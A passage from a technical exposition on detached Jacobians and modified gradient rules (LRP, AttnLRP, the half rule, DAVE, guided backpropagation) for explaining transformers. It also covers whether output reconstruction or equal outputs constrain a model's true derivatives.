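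How often is attention saturated enough for the omitted term to be small? Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, derives an exact measure of how easily the weights shift:

θ(p) = 4 max p(S)(1 − p(S)).

Here S is any subset of the keys and p(S) is its total weight. At the usual softmax temperature of 1, θ is the largest total change in the weights per unit change in the scores, when each score can move up or down independently. θ ranges from 0 to 1.

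θ is 0.04 if one key has a weight of 0.99, and 0.36 if one has a weight of 0.9. But attention can be concentrated without being saturated. The weights (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) give θ = 1, because the keys can be divided into two groups with half the weight each. θ is always at least 1 minus the square of the largest weight, so it is at least 0.91 when the largest weight is 0.3.

Emadi measured this in three training runs of a GPT-2-style model with 774 million parameters. Attention became much more concentrated, with the average largest weight rising from 0.010 to 0.174. Yet the median of a lower bound on θ was at least 0.995 in every sampled layer at every checkpoint. Only a minority of attention rows came close to saturation, some with largest weights near 0.9. The runs covered only the first 2,000 training steps, so fully trained models may have more saturated rows.

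A high θ means the weights can shift easily, but the omitted term also depends on how much the values differ and how strongly the input affects the scores. Emadi bounds the two paths separately. The bound for the kept path grows with the size of the value matrix. The bound for the omitted path also grows with the sizes of the query and key matrices and the square of the input's size. These are upper bounds, so they don't show which path is larger in a given model.

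The omission also affects which tokens seem important. If a prompt asks for the second name in a list, the word "second" may matter mainly because it changes which name the model attends to. With attention frozen, the Jacobian leaves out that influence and includes only what the word contributes through its value vector.

In return, the detached Jacobian is much simpler. In *SCALAR*, a benchmark for interpretability tools, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) estimate that the full Jacobian of a self-attention layer in GPT-2 Small would take 2.25 terabytes for 1,024 tokens. When the attention weights are treated as constants, each head requires storing only its table of weights and one fixed matrix shared by every pair of tokens.

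### How the omitted terms combine over depth

A residual layer adds its branch (attention or a feedforward layer, with the normalization before it) to the stream. Write B for the detached Jacobian of the branch and E for its omitted term. The layer's true Jacobian is I + B + E, and its detached Jacobian is I + B. For two layers, the difference between the products is

(I + B₂ + E₂)(I + B₁ + E₁) − (I + B₂)(I + B₁) = E₂(I + B₁) + (I + B₂ + E₂)E₁.

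The same pattern holds for any number of layers:

J − J⁺ = Σ (true Jacobian after layer ℓ) · E_ℓ · (detached Jacobian before layer ℓ),

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ. This is exact, not an approximation for small E. Later layers can amplify the error from an early layer, shrink it or cancel it.

The total error depends on whether the errors from each layer accumulate or cancel. In a chain of 28 scalar layers with B = 0.1 and E = 0.02, each layer multiplies a small change by 1.12, or by 1.10 in the detached version. The error per layer is under 2%, but after 28 layers the true derivative is 66% larger than the detached one. If E alternates between +0.02 and −0.02, the two differ by only 0.5%. With random signs, the difference would typically be about 10%.

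In a real network, B and E are matrices, and multiplying out the product gives a sum over paths that each take the identity, B or E at every layer. J⁺ includes only the paths that never take E. Everett split the true Jacobian of untrained networks with 48 feedforward blocks into paths in a similar way, but without separating B from E. At the standard branch scale, the paths through exactly three branches contributed the most. Each of those contains eight combinations of B and E, and J⁺ keeps only the one without E. How much is lost depends on the sizes and directions of the other seven.

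The omitted terms of separate components can't simply be added up either. Suppose that the whole residual stream h grows by 1%. In a gated layer on its own, the true response would be larger than J⁺ predicts. But the normalization in front of the layer cancels the growth (ignoring ε), so the gate receives the same input as before and the branch output f(h) doesn't change at all. For the complete residual layer,

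(I + B + E)h = h,  (I + B)h = h + f(h).

The omitted term along h is exactly −f(h), whatever the attention or the gate inside the branch would do on its own.

A few layers can account for much of what the detached Jacobian leaves out. In Gemma-4-12B, Lee measured how much the backward pass from layer 21 to layer 11 amplified a gradient on five image prompts. The median amplification was 21-fold. Detaching the gates in layers 19 to 21, only at the image positions, reduced it to about 7-fold. Detaching the other factor of the gated product in the same places left it at 21-fold. Most of the amplification therefore depended on derivatives through the gates of those three layers, which Golden's method omits.

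Unlike the earlier normalizations, the last one has no path around it for the stream. If its learned scales are all equal and ε is negligible, the model's output embedding y points in the same direction as the final stream. The true Jacobian of this normalization removes every change in that direction, so Jx is perpendicular to y. As a reconstruction of y, Jx then has a relative error of at least 100%, even if every earlier layer is linear. Real models have unequal scales, so the angle isn't exactly 90 degrees, but this effect helps explain why the true Jacobian did so badly in Golden's reconstruction test.

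## Other rules for changing the backward pass

The chain rule gives a network's Jacobian as a product of one matrix per layer, J = J_L ⋯ J₂J₁. A modified gradient replaces some of these matrices with others:

M = M_L ⋯ M₂M₁.

Detaching is one way to replace local derivatives in the backward pass. Other methods choose the replacements to make the inputs' scores add up to the output, to produce clearer visualizations, or to train a network whose true derivative is zero.

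### Relevance that adds up

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from one output score, such as a class score, and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. The shares are called relevance, and their total must stay the same from layer to layer, which is called the conservation requirement. For example, the linear unit y = 2a + 3b outputs 5 when a = 4 and b = −1. If the unit's relevance is 5, LRP assigns 8 to a and −3 to b, the terms they contribute to the sum.

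For a layer with input x and output y, LRP can use a matrix M in place of the layer's Jacobian:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (Mⱼᵢ xᵢ / yⱼ) R(yⱼ).

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al.) shows that if M is the true Jacobian, the result is the same as gradient × input, which multiplies each input by its derivative. The relevance of all the inputs adds up to Σⱼ ((Mx)ⱼ / yⱼ) R(yⱼ), so the layer conserves relevance for every distribution over the outputs only if Mx = y. This is Golden's reconstruction condition, applied to each layer separately.

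Ali and colleagues found two places where gradient × input breaks this condition in a transformer. In LayerNorm, nearly all the relevance disappears because the true Jacobian maps the layer's input almost to zero. In attention, the total changes by an amount that depends on twice the covariance between the scores and the inputs. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, since the scores depend on the inputs. The factor is two because each score multiplies a query by a key, and both grow with the input.

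One rule is to detach the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator, then compute gradient × input as usual. On two trained transformers, the resulting scores summed to nearly the model's output, with small discrepancies probably due to bias terms. With the ordinary gradient, the sums for a digit classifier were almost anticorrelated with its outputs.

Ali and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify important words. They replaced every word of a text with an "unknown" token, restored the words from the highest score to the lowest, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve for two sets of movie reviews (IMDB and SST-2) and a set of tweets labeled by emotion. A larger area means the scores identify important words better.

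| Backward pass | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights detached | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| LayerNorm denominator detached | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both detached | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement comes from the LayerNorm rule, and detaching only the attention weights made the IMDB result slightly worse. Both findings are consistent with the near-total loss of relevance in LayerNorm.

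This matrix differs slightly from Golden's detached Jacobian. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that early versions of LRP for transformers, including this one, had no special rule for the activation functions in feedforward layers.

### Propagating relevance through the attention weights

When the attention weights are detached, queries and keys receive no relevance. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) consider this a serious omission, so in *AttnLRP* they also propagate relevance through the weights. Their method splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, both where the weights multiply the values and where the queries multiply the keys. For the softmax between these two products, it uses gradient × input with the true derivative. It treats normalization as Ali and colleagues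 do, and it passes all the relevance of an activation function to its single input, which for SiLU amounts to detaching the sigmoid.

To compare this with frozen attention, write K for the part of the attention layer's Jacobian that runs through the values and W for the part that runs through the weights. The true Jacobian is K + W, and frozen attention keeps K. AttnLRP uses

½K + ¼W.

AttnLRP halves the gradient at each of the two matrix products in attention. At the product of attention weights and values, it halves both the part of the Jacobian that goes through the values and the part that goes through the weights. At the product of queries and keys, it halves the weights part again. Multiplying by the input gives v̄ + 2C for the true Jacobian, v̄ for frozen attention and ½(v̄ + C) for AttnLRP, where v̄ is the attention output and C is the covariance between the scores and the values.

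For two keys with scores 1 and 0 and values 1 and −1, the output is 0.462 and C is 0.393. The true Jacobian gives 1.249, frozen attention gives 0.462 and AttnLRP gives 0.428. AttnLRP therefore doesn't reproduce the attention output. Achtibat and colleagues accept this discrepancy because softmax produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. They treat that part of its output as a bias, which absorbs some of the relevance.

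Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measuring the area between the two curves. For Llama 2 7B predicting words in Wikipedia articles, the area was 10.93 with AttnLRP, 7.85 with frozen attention and 0.18 with gradient × input. They also tested question answering, where the highest-scoring token should lie within the marked answer. For Mixtral 8x7B, it did so 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with frozen attention, compared with 94% and 91% for Flan-T5-XL. They attribute the large gap for Mixtral to its gated feedforward layers and the softmax that chooses between them, so the gap does not measure what the attention weights contribute.

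Frozen attention did better in a different test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) masked each token in turn and compared the change in the output of BERT, an older language model, with the token's relevance. On SST, the correlation was 0.52 with frozen attention and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On IMDB, the two were about equal (0.26 and 0.25). Freezing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. Freezing may help because the softmax derivative describes small changes in the scores, whereas masking a token is a large change.

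Which method does better can depend on the test, even on the same data. When You and colleagues removed SST tokens in order of relevance, as in the AttnLRP experiments, AttnLRP did slightly better than frozen attention (0.83 against 0.79).

They also found that AttnLRP can give different scores for the same function. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, equal splitting first gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the pair, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. The true gradient is (12, 8, 6) either way. Splitting the total equally among all three factors would give each of them 8, but the software would have to recognize the two multiplications as a single product. In a small attention network without softmax, changing only the order of multiplication produced scores that correlated at 0.79 with the original ones.

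Some researchers nevertheless use AttnLRP as a substitute for the gradient. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) study transformers that forecast time series. They prove that, under standard assumptions, a past value directly influences a variable only if a certain average squared derivative is above zero. To find these influences, they rank the candidates by average absolute relevance, which they expect to be less noisy than the derivatives. This matched or outperformed established methods in their simulations, but the proof doesn't extend to relevance.

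### The half rule for gated layers

Gradient × input counts the output of a gated product twice. The half rule corrects this by halving the derivative of the product:

```python
y = a * b
y = 0.5 * y + 0.5 * y.detach()
```

The value of y stays the same. In the earlier example of ab at (2, 3), this gives the gradient (1.5, 1), which reconstructs the output of 6 and points in the same direction as the true gradient. Detaching a instead gives a gradient 56 degrees away from the true one, and detaching b gives one 34 degrees away.

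The half rule therefore preserves the relative influence of a and b, but it predicts only half of any small change. If a rises from 2 to 2.1, the product rises by 0.3, and the half rule predicts 0.15.

The alternative is to give all the relevance to one factor, which Arras and colleagues call "signal-take-all". Researchers first used it for recurrent networks, where a gate controls how much of a signal passes. Golden's method does the same in gated feedforward layers by detaching the gate.

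*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines the half rule with detached attention weights, normalization scales and activation factors, and uses the result to predict the effects of replacing internal activations. The table compares these choices with the earlier ones.

| Method | Attention weights | Normalization scale | Activation function | Gated product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
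| Golden | detached | detached | factor detached | whole gate detached |
| Ali and colleagues | detached | detached | true derivative | true derivative |
| Achtibat and colleagues | true softmax derivative, products halved | detached | factor detached | halved |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | detached | detached | factor detached | halved |

In a full model, the half rule no longer keeps the true direction. In the gated unit SiLU(g) · u, it gives exactly half the true derivative for u. For g, the sigmoid is also detached, so the result is 40% of the true derivative at g = 2 and has the wrong sign at g = −2. The residual connection changes the direction too, because the identity path keeps its full derivative while the rule halves the gated branch.

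Some rules change the backward pass even through linear layers, whose derivatives are exact and constant. The γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight to reduce noise. Achtibat and colleagues found that adding the γ-rule to frozen attention in a vision transformer raised the score on their replacement test from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19, so the rule used for linear layers mattered far more here than the rule used for attention.

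### DAVE and vision transformers

Vision transformers treat patches of an image as tokens. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) writes each layer of a vision transformer as A(x)x plus a constant and splits its derivative into the same two terms as before. It calls A(x) the effective transformation, and it calls the term that comes from the change in A the operator variation. DAVE detaches A in the forward pass, so the backward pass keeps only the effective transformation and returns the detached Jacobian.

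They drop the operator variation because it can turn tiny fluctuations in A into large derivatives. Suppose f(x) = A(x)x with A(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x). A stays within 1% of 1, but near x = 1 the true slope of f swings between about −9 and 11. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises by roughly 0.1. The detached slope predicts this rise well, while the prediction from the true slope may be off by a factor of ten or more.

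This is a good argument for detaching A when it fluctuates around a steady value. But if A changes systematically with the input, as when a gate opens, that change is part of the response, and dropping it makes the prediction worse.

DAVE then makes 50 copies of the image, rotates each by up to 20 degrees and adds noise. It computes the detached Jacobian for each copy, undoes the rotation, and averages the results. This removes grid patterns caused by the patches. The average still omits the operator variation, because every matrix in it does. It is also no longer guaranteed to reproduce the output for the original image.

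Wróbel and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring location falls on the right object. On DeiT-III, it did so 65.8% of the time with DAVE, 53.8% with AttnLRP and 30.0% with gradient × input. Averaging the ordinary gradient over noisy copies gave 31.5%, so noise averaging alone doesn't explain DAVE's advantage, though the rotations may contribute. They also measured the share of the total score that falls inside the object's bounding box, and there an older LRP method beat DAVE on one of the four models (80.8% against 78.6%).

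*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests frozen attention more directly, using another LRP method on a vision transformer. The localization score was 0.711 with the attention weights frozen and 0.624 with the full gradient through the attention block. These tests give higher scores to maps that highlight the labeled object, but a map could do that without describing the model's derivatives, or even when the model relies on the background.

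### Guided backpropagation and deconvolution

Two older rules for image networks change how gradients pass through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient back through the unit if the unit was on in the forward pass. Deconvolution instead passes it back if the gradient is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both conditions. If a unit was on and receives a gradient of −2, ordinary backpropagation passes on −2 and the other two methods pass on 0.

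These rules depend on the sign of the incoming gradient, so no fixed matrix can represent them. With a matrix, negating the output direction would only negate the result, but with guided backpropagation it can produce a completely different picture.

The pictures are much sharper than those from the ordinary gradient, but Nie, Zhang and Patel found that they hardly change with the class (*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, 2018). For a photo of a tabby cat, each method gave almost the same picture for the predicted class as for a randomly chosen one.

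They explain this using a small convolutional network with random weights. For each patch of the image, the gradient is a weighted sum of the filters that responded to it, all of which have a positive dot product with the patch. In the ordinary gradient, the weights in this sum have random signs, so the result looks like noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the component the filters share, which is the patch itself, adds up. With enough filters, the result approximates the input image, whichever class score is differentiated. Deconvolution behaves similarly if the network also has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region.

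The proof for random weights doesn't directly apply to trained networks, but other experiments supported the same conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two tests, one that randomizes the network's parameters and one that randomizes the training labels. A faithful picture should change in both cases. The ordinary gradient passed and guided backpropagation failed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found a weakness in the parameter test, which is that its result depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a clearly different picture for a random network, so it passed the test, as did the ordinary gradient. The findings may be compatible, since a picture can depend on which features a network has learned without depending on which class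 score the researcher chose.

### Rules that ignore later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) identified a different problem with several LRP rules. The z⁺-rule propagates only positive contributions, so each layer's matrix has no negative entries. The paper proves that an infinite product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal.

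A rank-one matrix maps every vector onto the same line. Suppose every layer uses the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After one layer, relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.3), and relevance that starts as (0, 1) becomes (0.3, 0.7). After ten layers, both are within 0.0001 of (0.5, 0.5). The backward pass starts at the output, so if every vector ends up on the same line, the later layers can change only the size or sign of the scores, not their pattern.

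Sixt and colleagues observed this in the image network VGG-16, where the z⁺-rule gave nearly identical pictures for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". A common LRP variant that includes some negative contributions also converged in their tests. DeepLIFT, which uses differences from a reference input, did not converge, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which isn't a product of fixed matrices.

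The theorem also does not cover the detached Jacobian of a transformer, because the value, output and feedforward matrices have both positive and negative entries. Attention rollout comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions because it multiplies only the matrices of attention weights, which are never negative.

A detached Jacobian can still be close to rank one for other reasons, as Golden's matrices for the first token were. The gradients of different output words' scores at that token then point along nearly the same line, except for words whose scores barely depend on the dominant output direction. Detaching isn't necessarily to blame, since Everett found that the effective rank of the true Jacobian also falls sharply with depth in untrained networks.

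### Straight-through estimators

Straight-through estimators are rules for training networks rather than explaining them. Rounding, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the ordinary gradient gives no information about how to adjust the number being rounded. A straight-through estimator rounds in the forward pass but uses a derivative of 1 in the backward pass, as if the rounding had not happened. In PyTorch, `x + (x.round() - x).detach()` does this. At x = 2.3, its value is 2 and its derivative is 1. Detaching here adds a derivative where the true one is zero, whereas Golden's method uses it to remove part of a derivative. Developers use such rules to train networks with low-precision weights, and judge them by the trained network's performance rather than by how closely the gradient matches the true one.

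## Whether equal outputs imply equal derivatives

The rules for gated layers show that different matrices can reproduce the same output, so matching the output at one input doesn't determine the derivative there. But if two functions have equal outputs at every point near an input, their Jacobians at that input are equal too. The table lists five kinds of agreement, from weakest to strongest.

| What agrees | What follows for the derivatives |
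|---|---|
| A matrix times the input equals the output, at one input | Nothing |
| Two functions have equal outputs at finitely many inputs | Nothing |
| Two functions differ by at most ε throughout a region | Nothing at any single point |
| The same, and the second derivative of the difference is at most M | The slopes differ by at most √(2εM), away from the region's edges |
| Two functions are equal throughout an open region | The derivatives are equal |

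### One matrix at one input

The condition Mx = f(x) gives one equation for each row of M, and each row has as many unknowns as the input has coordinates. For Llama 3.2 3B with a single input token, that makes 3,072 equations for 9,437,184 unknown entries. One solution exists for every function and every nonzero input:

f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖².

Multiplying this matrix by x gives f(x), because xᵀx = ‖x‖². All its rows are multiples of xᵀ, so its rank is one, or zero if f(x) = 0. Every other solution is this matrix plus some matrix N with Nx = 0.

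For the earlier function f(a, b) = (ab, a + 3b) at (2, 5), the rank-one matrix has rows (0.69, 1.72) and (1.17, 2.93). Multiplying it by the input gives the correct output, (10, 17), although the true Jacobian has rows (5, 2) and (1, 3). Any other function that outputs (10, 17) at this input has the same rank-one matrix, so the matrix contains no information about how the function works. The vector (5, −2) is perpendicular to the input, so adding 100 times that vector to the top row gives (500.69, −198.28) and leaves the product with the input unchanged.

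The rank-one matrix also raises a problem for Golden's analysis of singular vectors. With several tokens, its counterpart for token i is

y xᵢᵀ / Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖²,

where y is the output embedding. Each of these matrices has a stable rank of exactly 1, slightly below the averages that Golden found for first tokens. The left singular vector points along y, so it decodes to the model's own prediction. The right singular vector points along the token's embedding, so it decodes to the token itself. For the Marin prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, this would give "most" on the output side and "bridge", "Marin" and "is" on the input side. Golden found all of these words in the singular vectors of the detached Jacobian, but anyone could obtain them from the input and the output alone.

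Golden's matrices contain more than a rank-one matrix could. In Qwen 3 14B, for example, some singular vectors with smaller singular values decode to words such as "coast" and "route". Golden also argues that the low rank shows a few singular vectors can approximate the entire forward computation, but at a single input, one singular vector is enough for any function. Better evidence would be a low rank in the true Jacobian, or a few directions that work for many different prompts.

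Whether a matrix reproduces the output also depends on where zero falls on the input scale. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same values shifted to run from −1 to 0. The two networks have identical outputs and gradients, but their gradient × input differs.

At x = 0.5, the function 2x has an output of 1 and a slope of 2, so the slope times the input equals the output. If we shift the origin by 1 so that the same point is at −0.5, the output and slope stay the same, but the input must now be multiplied by −2 to give the output. The choice of zero as the origin is less arbitrary in a language model without bias terms, since its linear layers map zero to zero.

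### What the architecture adds

One can defend the detached Jacobian as more than an arbitrary solution of Mx = f(x), because it combines the network's weight matrices with the attention weights, normalization scales and gates that the network used on that input. It also reproduces the output of each layer, as Golden shows. The rank-one matrix is built without any of this structure.

Reproducing every layer's output does not exclude the rank-one matrix, however. Suppose that the first layer turns x into h₁ and the second turns h₁ into h₂. Each layer has a rank-one matrix of its own, and their product is

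(h₂h₁ᵀ/‖h₁‖²)(h₁xᵀ/‖x‖²) = h₂xᵀ/‖x‖²,

which is the rank-one matrix for both layers together. The same cancellation works for any number of layers.

Requiring a formula that works at every input doesn't settle the matter either. For the product ab, consider the row

((1 + c)b, −ca).

For the product ab, the dot product of the vector ((1 + c)b, −ca) with the input (a, b) is ab for every number c. Setting c = 0 gives the gradient with b detached, c = −1 gives the gradient with a detached, and c = −½ gives the half rule. At (2, 3), c = 10 gives (33, −20), whose dot product with the input also equals the output, 6. The true gradient (b, a) is not in this family, because its dot product with the input is 2ab.

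J⁺ carries information about the network, but that information comes from the choice of which factors to detach. J⁺ is the true Jacobian of a frozen network, in which the attention weights, scales and gates keep the values they had at the original input, so it correctly describes how the frozen network would respond to any change in its input.

How well J⁺ describes the original network depends on how much the frozen factors would have changed with the input. A reconstruction test can't measure that, however small the error, because the two networks produce the same output at the input being tested.

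### Equal outputs at finitely many inputs

A language model's vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length. Two models could give identical outputs on all of them and still have different derivatives with respect to the embeddings at every prompt.

Suppose a one-dimensional function's only possible inputs are the whole numbers. Adding 100 · sin(2πx)/(2π) to the function leaves its output at every whole number unchanged but raises its slope there by 100. In higher dimensions, one can add a small local bump around each embedding that is zero at the embedding and has any chosen slope there.

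*Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cocola and Hand, 2020) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with very many hidden units can be trained to fit any values and any directional derivatives at a finite set of inputs, as long as the inputs are sufficiently separated. Two such networks could therefore have the same output at every training input but opposite slopes there.

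The Jacobian of a particular model is still unambiguous. The weights define a function on the whole embedding space, including the points between token embeddings, and automatic differentiation computes the derivative of that function. The ambiguity arises when someone tries to infer the derivative from outputs.

Latrémolière, Narayanappa and Vojtěchovský (2022) try to infer derivatives from outputs in *Estimating the Jacobian matrix of an unknown multivariate function from sample values*. They point out that dividing by a small distance amplifies any error in the outputs. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and each output has an independent error of about 0.001, the estimated slope has an error of about 0.14.

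Their method trains a network to produce a matrix Ĵ(a) for each sample a. The loss compares a with nearby samples b:

‖F(b) − F(a) − Ĵ(a)(b − a)‖² / ‖b − a‖².

This measures how well the matrix predicts a change in the output, whereas Golden's test measures how well it reproduces the output. The matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² would usually predict the change badly, because it gives no change for any step perpendicular to x. Latrémolière and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimated Jacobian, but only under assumptions about the function, the samples and the training loss. Without any such assumptions, the function could take any values between the samples.

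### Nearly equal outputs throughout a region

Covering a whole region instead of isolated points does not help if the outputs are only approximately equal. Adding

0.001 · sin(10⁶x)

to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1,000. Making the wave both lower and faster can shrink the change in output toward zero while the change in slope grows without limit.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, apply the same idea to a classifier's loss and add that very fast waves are not always necessary. When a classifier is confident and correct, its loss and the loss's gradient are both close to zero, so even a smooth error left over from training can be larger than the gradient.

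Two functions with nearly equal outputs must also have similar average slopes over a long enough distance. If their outputs differ by at most ε, their changes between any two inputs differ by at most 2ε, so their average slopes over a distance L differ by at most 2ε/L. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.002 over a distance of 1, but 2,000 over a distance of one millionth. Output agreement therefore constrains the effects of large input changes but not derivatives. In 16-bit bfloat16, rounding would hide a wave of height 0.001 in an output near 1, because the rounding step is several times larger.

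Equal predicted labels constrain the gradient even less than equal outputs do. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) consider a classifier that labels each input by the sign of a function h. They prove that, for any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function g, another classifier can assign the same label to every input while having the same gradient as g almost everywhere.

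The construction adds a constant to g where the label is positive and subtracts a constant where it is negative. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the new classifier has the same gradient as g except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary, where its output has to cross zero.

Black and colleagues also found large differences in practice. On German Credit, a credit-risk dataset, models with similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of the five most important features, even though their training differed only in the random seed or in a single training example. The models did not make identical predictions, so this result illustrates the theorem but is not an exact case of it. Combining several models into an ensemble roughly doubled the agreement on key measures, so some of the disagreement probably came from randomness in training.

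### A limit on curvature

The wave 0.001 · sin(10⁶x) combines tiny height with steep slopes by turning very sharply. Its second derivative reaches 10⁹. If the difference between two functions is at most ε everywhere on the line, and the second derivative of that difference is at most M, then their slopes differ by at most

√(2εM).

This bound goes back to work by Edmund Landau and Jacques Hadamard just before the First World War. Andrey Kolmogorov extended it to higher derivatives in 1939. Balazard's French-language survey, *Autour d'un problème extrémal étudié par Edmund Landau* (2020), describes the problem using a moving particle, where the input is time and the difference between the functions is the particle's position. The problem is to find how fast the particle can go if it must stay between −ε and ε and its acceleration is at most M.

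Suppose the particle has speed s at some moment. It then needs at least time s/M to stop, and travels at least s²/(2M) while stopping. The same argument with time reversed shows that it also traveled at least s²/(2M) before that moment, so it needs at least s²/M of room. Only 2ε is available, so s² ≤ 2εM.

With ε = 0.001 and M = 10, the slopes differ by at most 0.14. Halving this bound requires outputs four times closer. For the fast wave, M = 10⁹ and the bound is about 1,414, so the wave's slope of 1,000 is about 71% of the maximum. For smoother functions, where M limits the fourth derivative instead of the second, the bound shrinks faster as ε decreases, in proportion to ε^¾ instead of √ε.

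The argument needs room on both sides of the input. On an interval of length T, the bound that Balazard gives, rewritten for general ε and M, is

2ε/T + MT/2.

If the interval is very short, the difference can be a straight line from −ε to ε, with slope 2ε/T. With the same ε and M as before, the slopes can differ by about 1 on an interval of length 0.002. On longer intervals, using only a shorter piece gives a better bound. If the interval is at least 0.02 long, the slopes differ by at most 0.2 everywhere, including at the ends, and by at most 0.14 at points more than 0.015 from either end.

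Shadrin (2012), in *Landau–Kolmogorov inequality revisited*, proves that the largest possible slope occurs at an end of the interval, whichever higher derivative is bounded. Output agreement therefore constrains derivatives least at the edge of the tested region.

The inequality extends to functions of many variables because it applies along every straight line through an input. If the difference between two functions' outputs has length at most ε, and the second derivative of that difference along every line has length at most M, then the largest singular value of the difference between their Jacobians is at most √(2εM).

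The bound does not apply to ReLU networks, because its proof requires the slope to change gradually and a ReLU network's slope jumps at each kink. The second derivative is zero away from the kinks, but that does not justify setting M to zero. For example, a zigzag between −0.001 and 0.001 can be straight between its corners and still have slopes of 1,000 and −1,000. On an interval of length 1 it has 500,000 pieces, but about 19 small ReLU layers can build it, because each layer can fold its input and double the number of pieces.

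Transformers with smooth activation functions have a finite M on any bounded region because their normalization layers include a small constant, but M could still be very large. By scaling its weights, a network can compute SiLU(kt)/k instead of SiLU(t). As k grows, this function approaches ReLU and its largest second derivative grows in proportion to k. Golden describes the function that a language model computes as highly curved, which also suggests a large M.

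The inequality can't be used to infer a small derivative error from a small reconstruction error, because its ε must bound the error throughout a neighborhood of the input, and Golden's error describes a single point. Applying the inequality to J⁺ would require comparing the original network with the frozen one at nearby inputs and bounding the second derivative of their difference.

### Equal outputs throughout an open region

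If two differentiable functions are exactly equal throughout an open region, their Jacobians are equal at every point in it, because a derivative depends only on a function's values near the input. This holds even if very different programs compute the two functions. For instance, reordering a layer's hidden units and rearranging the weights to match changes neither the output nor the Jacobian.

Two programs that compute the same function everywhere have the same true gradient, but their modified gradients can differ because these also depend on how the function is written. For example, one programmer might compute the product ab with a as the gate and another with b as the gate. If each detaches the gate, they get different Jacobians. AttnLRP scores can also change with the order of multiplication.

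Transformers built from SiLU, softmax and normalization with a positive constant are analytic functions, meaning that near each input they equal their own Taylor series. Two analytic functions that agree exactly on any open region, however small, agree everywhere. By contrast, two ReLU networks can agree in one region and differ in the next.

Exact equality on a region requires a proof, because no finite number of tests can establish it. For example, one can show that two programs differ only in the order of their hidden units.

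### Equal outputs on the data

Real data often occupy only a thin part of the input space. Most combinations of pixel values, for example, look like noise. If two functions agree on a smooth surface that contains the data, their derivatives agree along the surface but can differ in directions that leave it.

Suppose two inputs a and b are always equal in the data. The functions 2a, a + b and 2b then have the same output on every example, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Their gradients with respect to (a, b) are nevertheless different: (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If a and b both rise by 1, all three outputs rise by 2, but if only a rises by 1, the outputs rise by 2, 1 and 0 respectively.

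This matters when a simple model is used to explain a complicated one. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a credit-scoring model that has learned to give low scores to everyone in a particular ethnic group, most of whom have low incomes. A simple model that uses only income could reproduce its scores quite accurately. Anyone who relied on the simple model to explain the original would wrongly conclude that the original was unbiased.

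Potyka and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens to the output when a feature changes. Increasing a feature with a positive score should raise the output, at least near the input, and the size of the score should reflect the size of the effect. They prove that any method whose scores are proportional to the changes in output is either equivalent to the gradient or relies on a worse approximation of the model. The definition of the Jacobian follows the same reasoning.

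By that standard, J⁺ is a worse approximation than J wherever the two differ. But Potyka and colleagues limit their argument to continuous data. They attribute the noisy gradients others have reported for text and images to words and pixel values being discrete. Their theorem therefore supports using the true Jacobian to describe the effect of small changes in an embedding, but doesn't show that the Jacobian predicts the effect of replacing a word.

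### Probabilities and logits

Whether two models agree also depends on which outputs are compared. A classifier usually computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret add the same function g(x) to every logit. Shifting all the logits equally doesn't change the softmax's output, so the probabilities, the loss and the loss's gradient stay the same. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

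A model with logits x and 0 gives the first class the same probability as a model with logits 101x and 100x, but the first logit has slope 1 in the first model and 101 in the second. The probabilities are equal everywhere, so their derivatives are too. The logits are different functions, so the rule about open regions doesn't require their derivatives to match.

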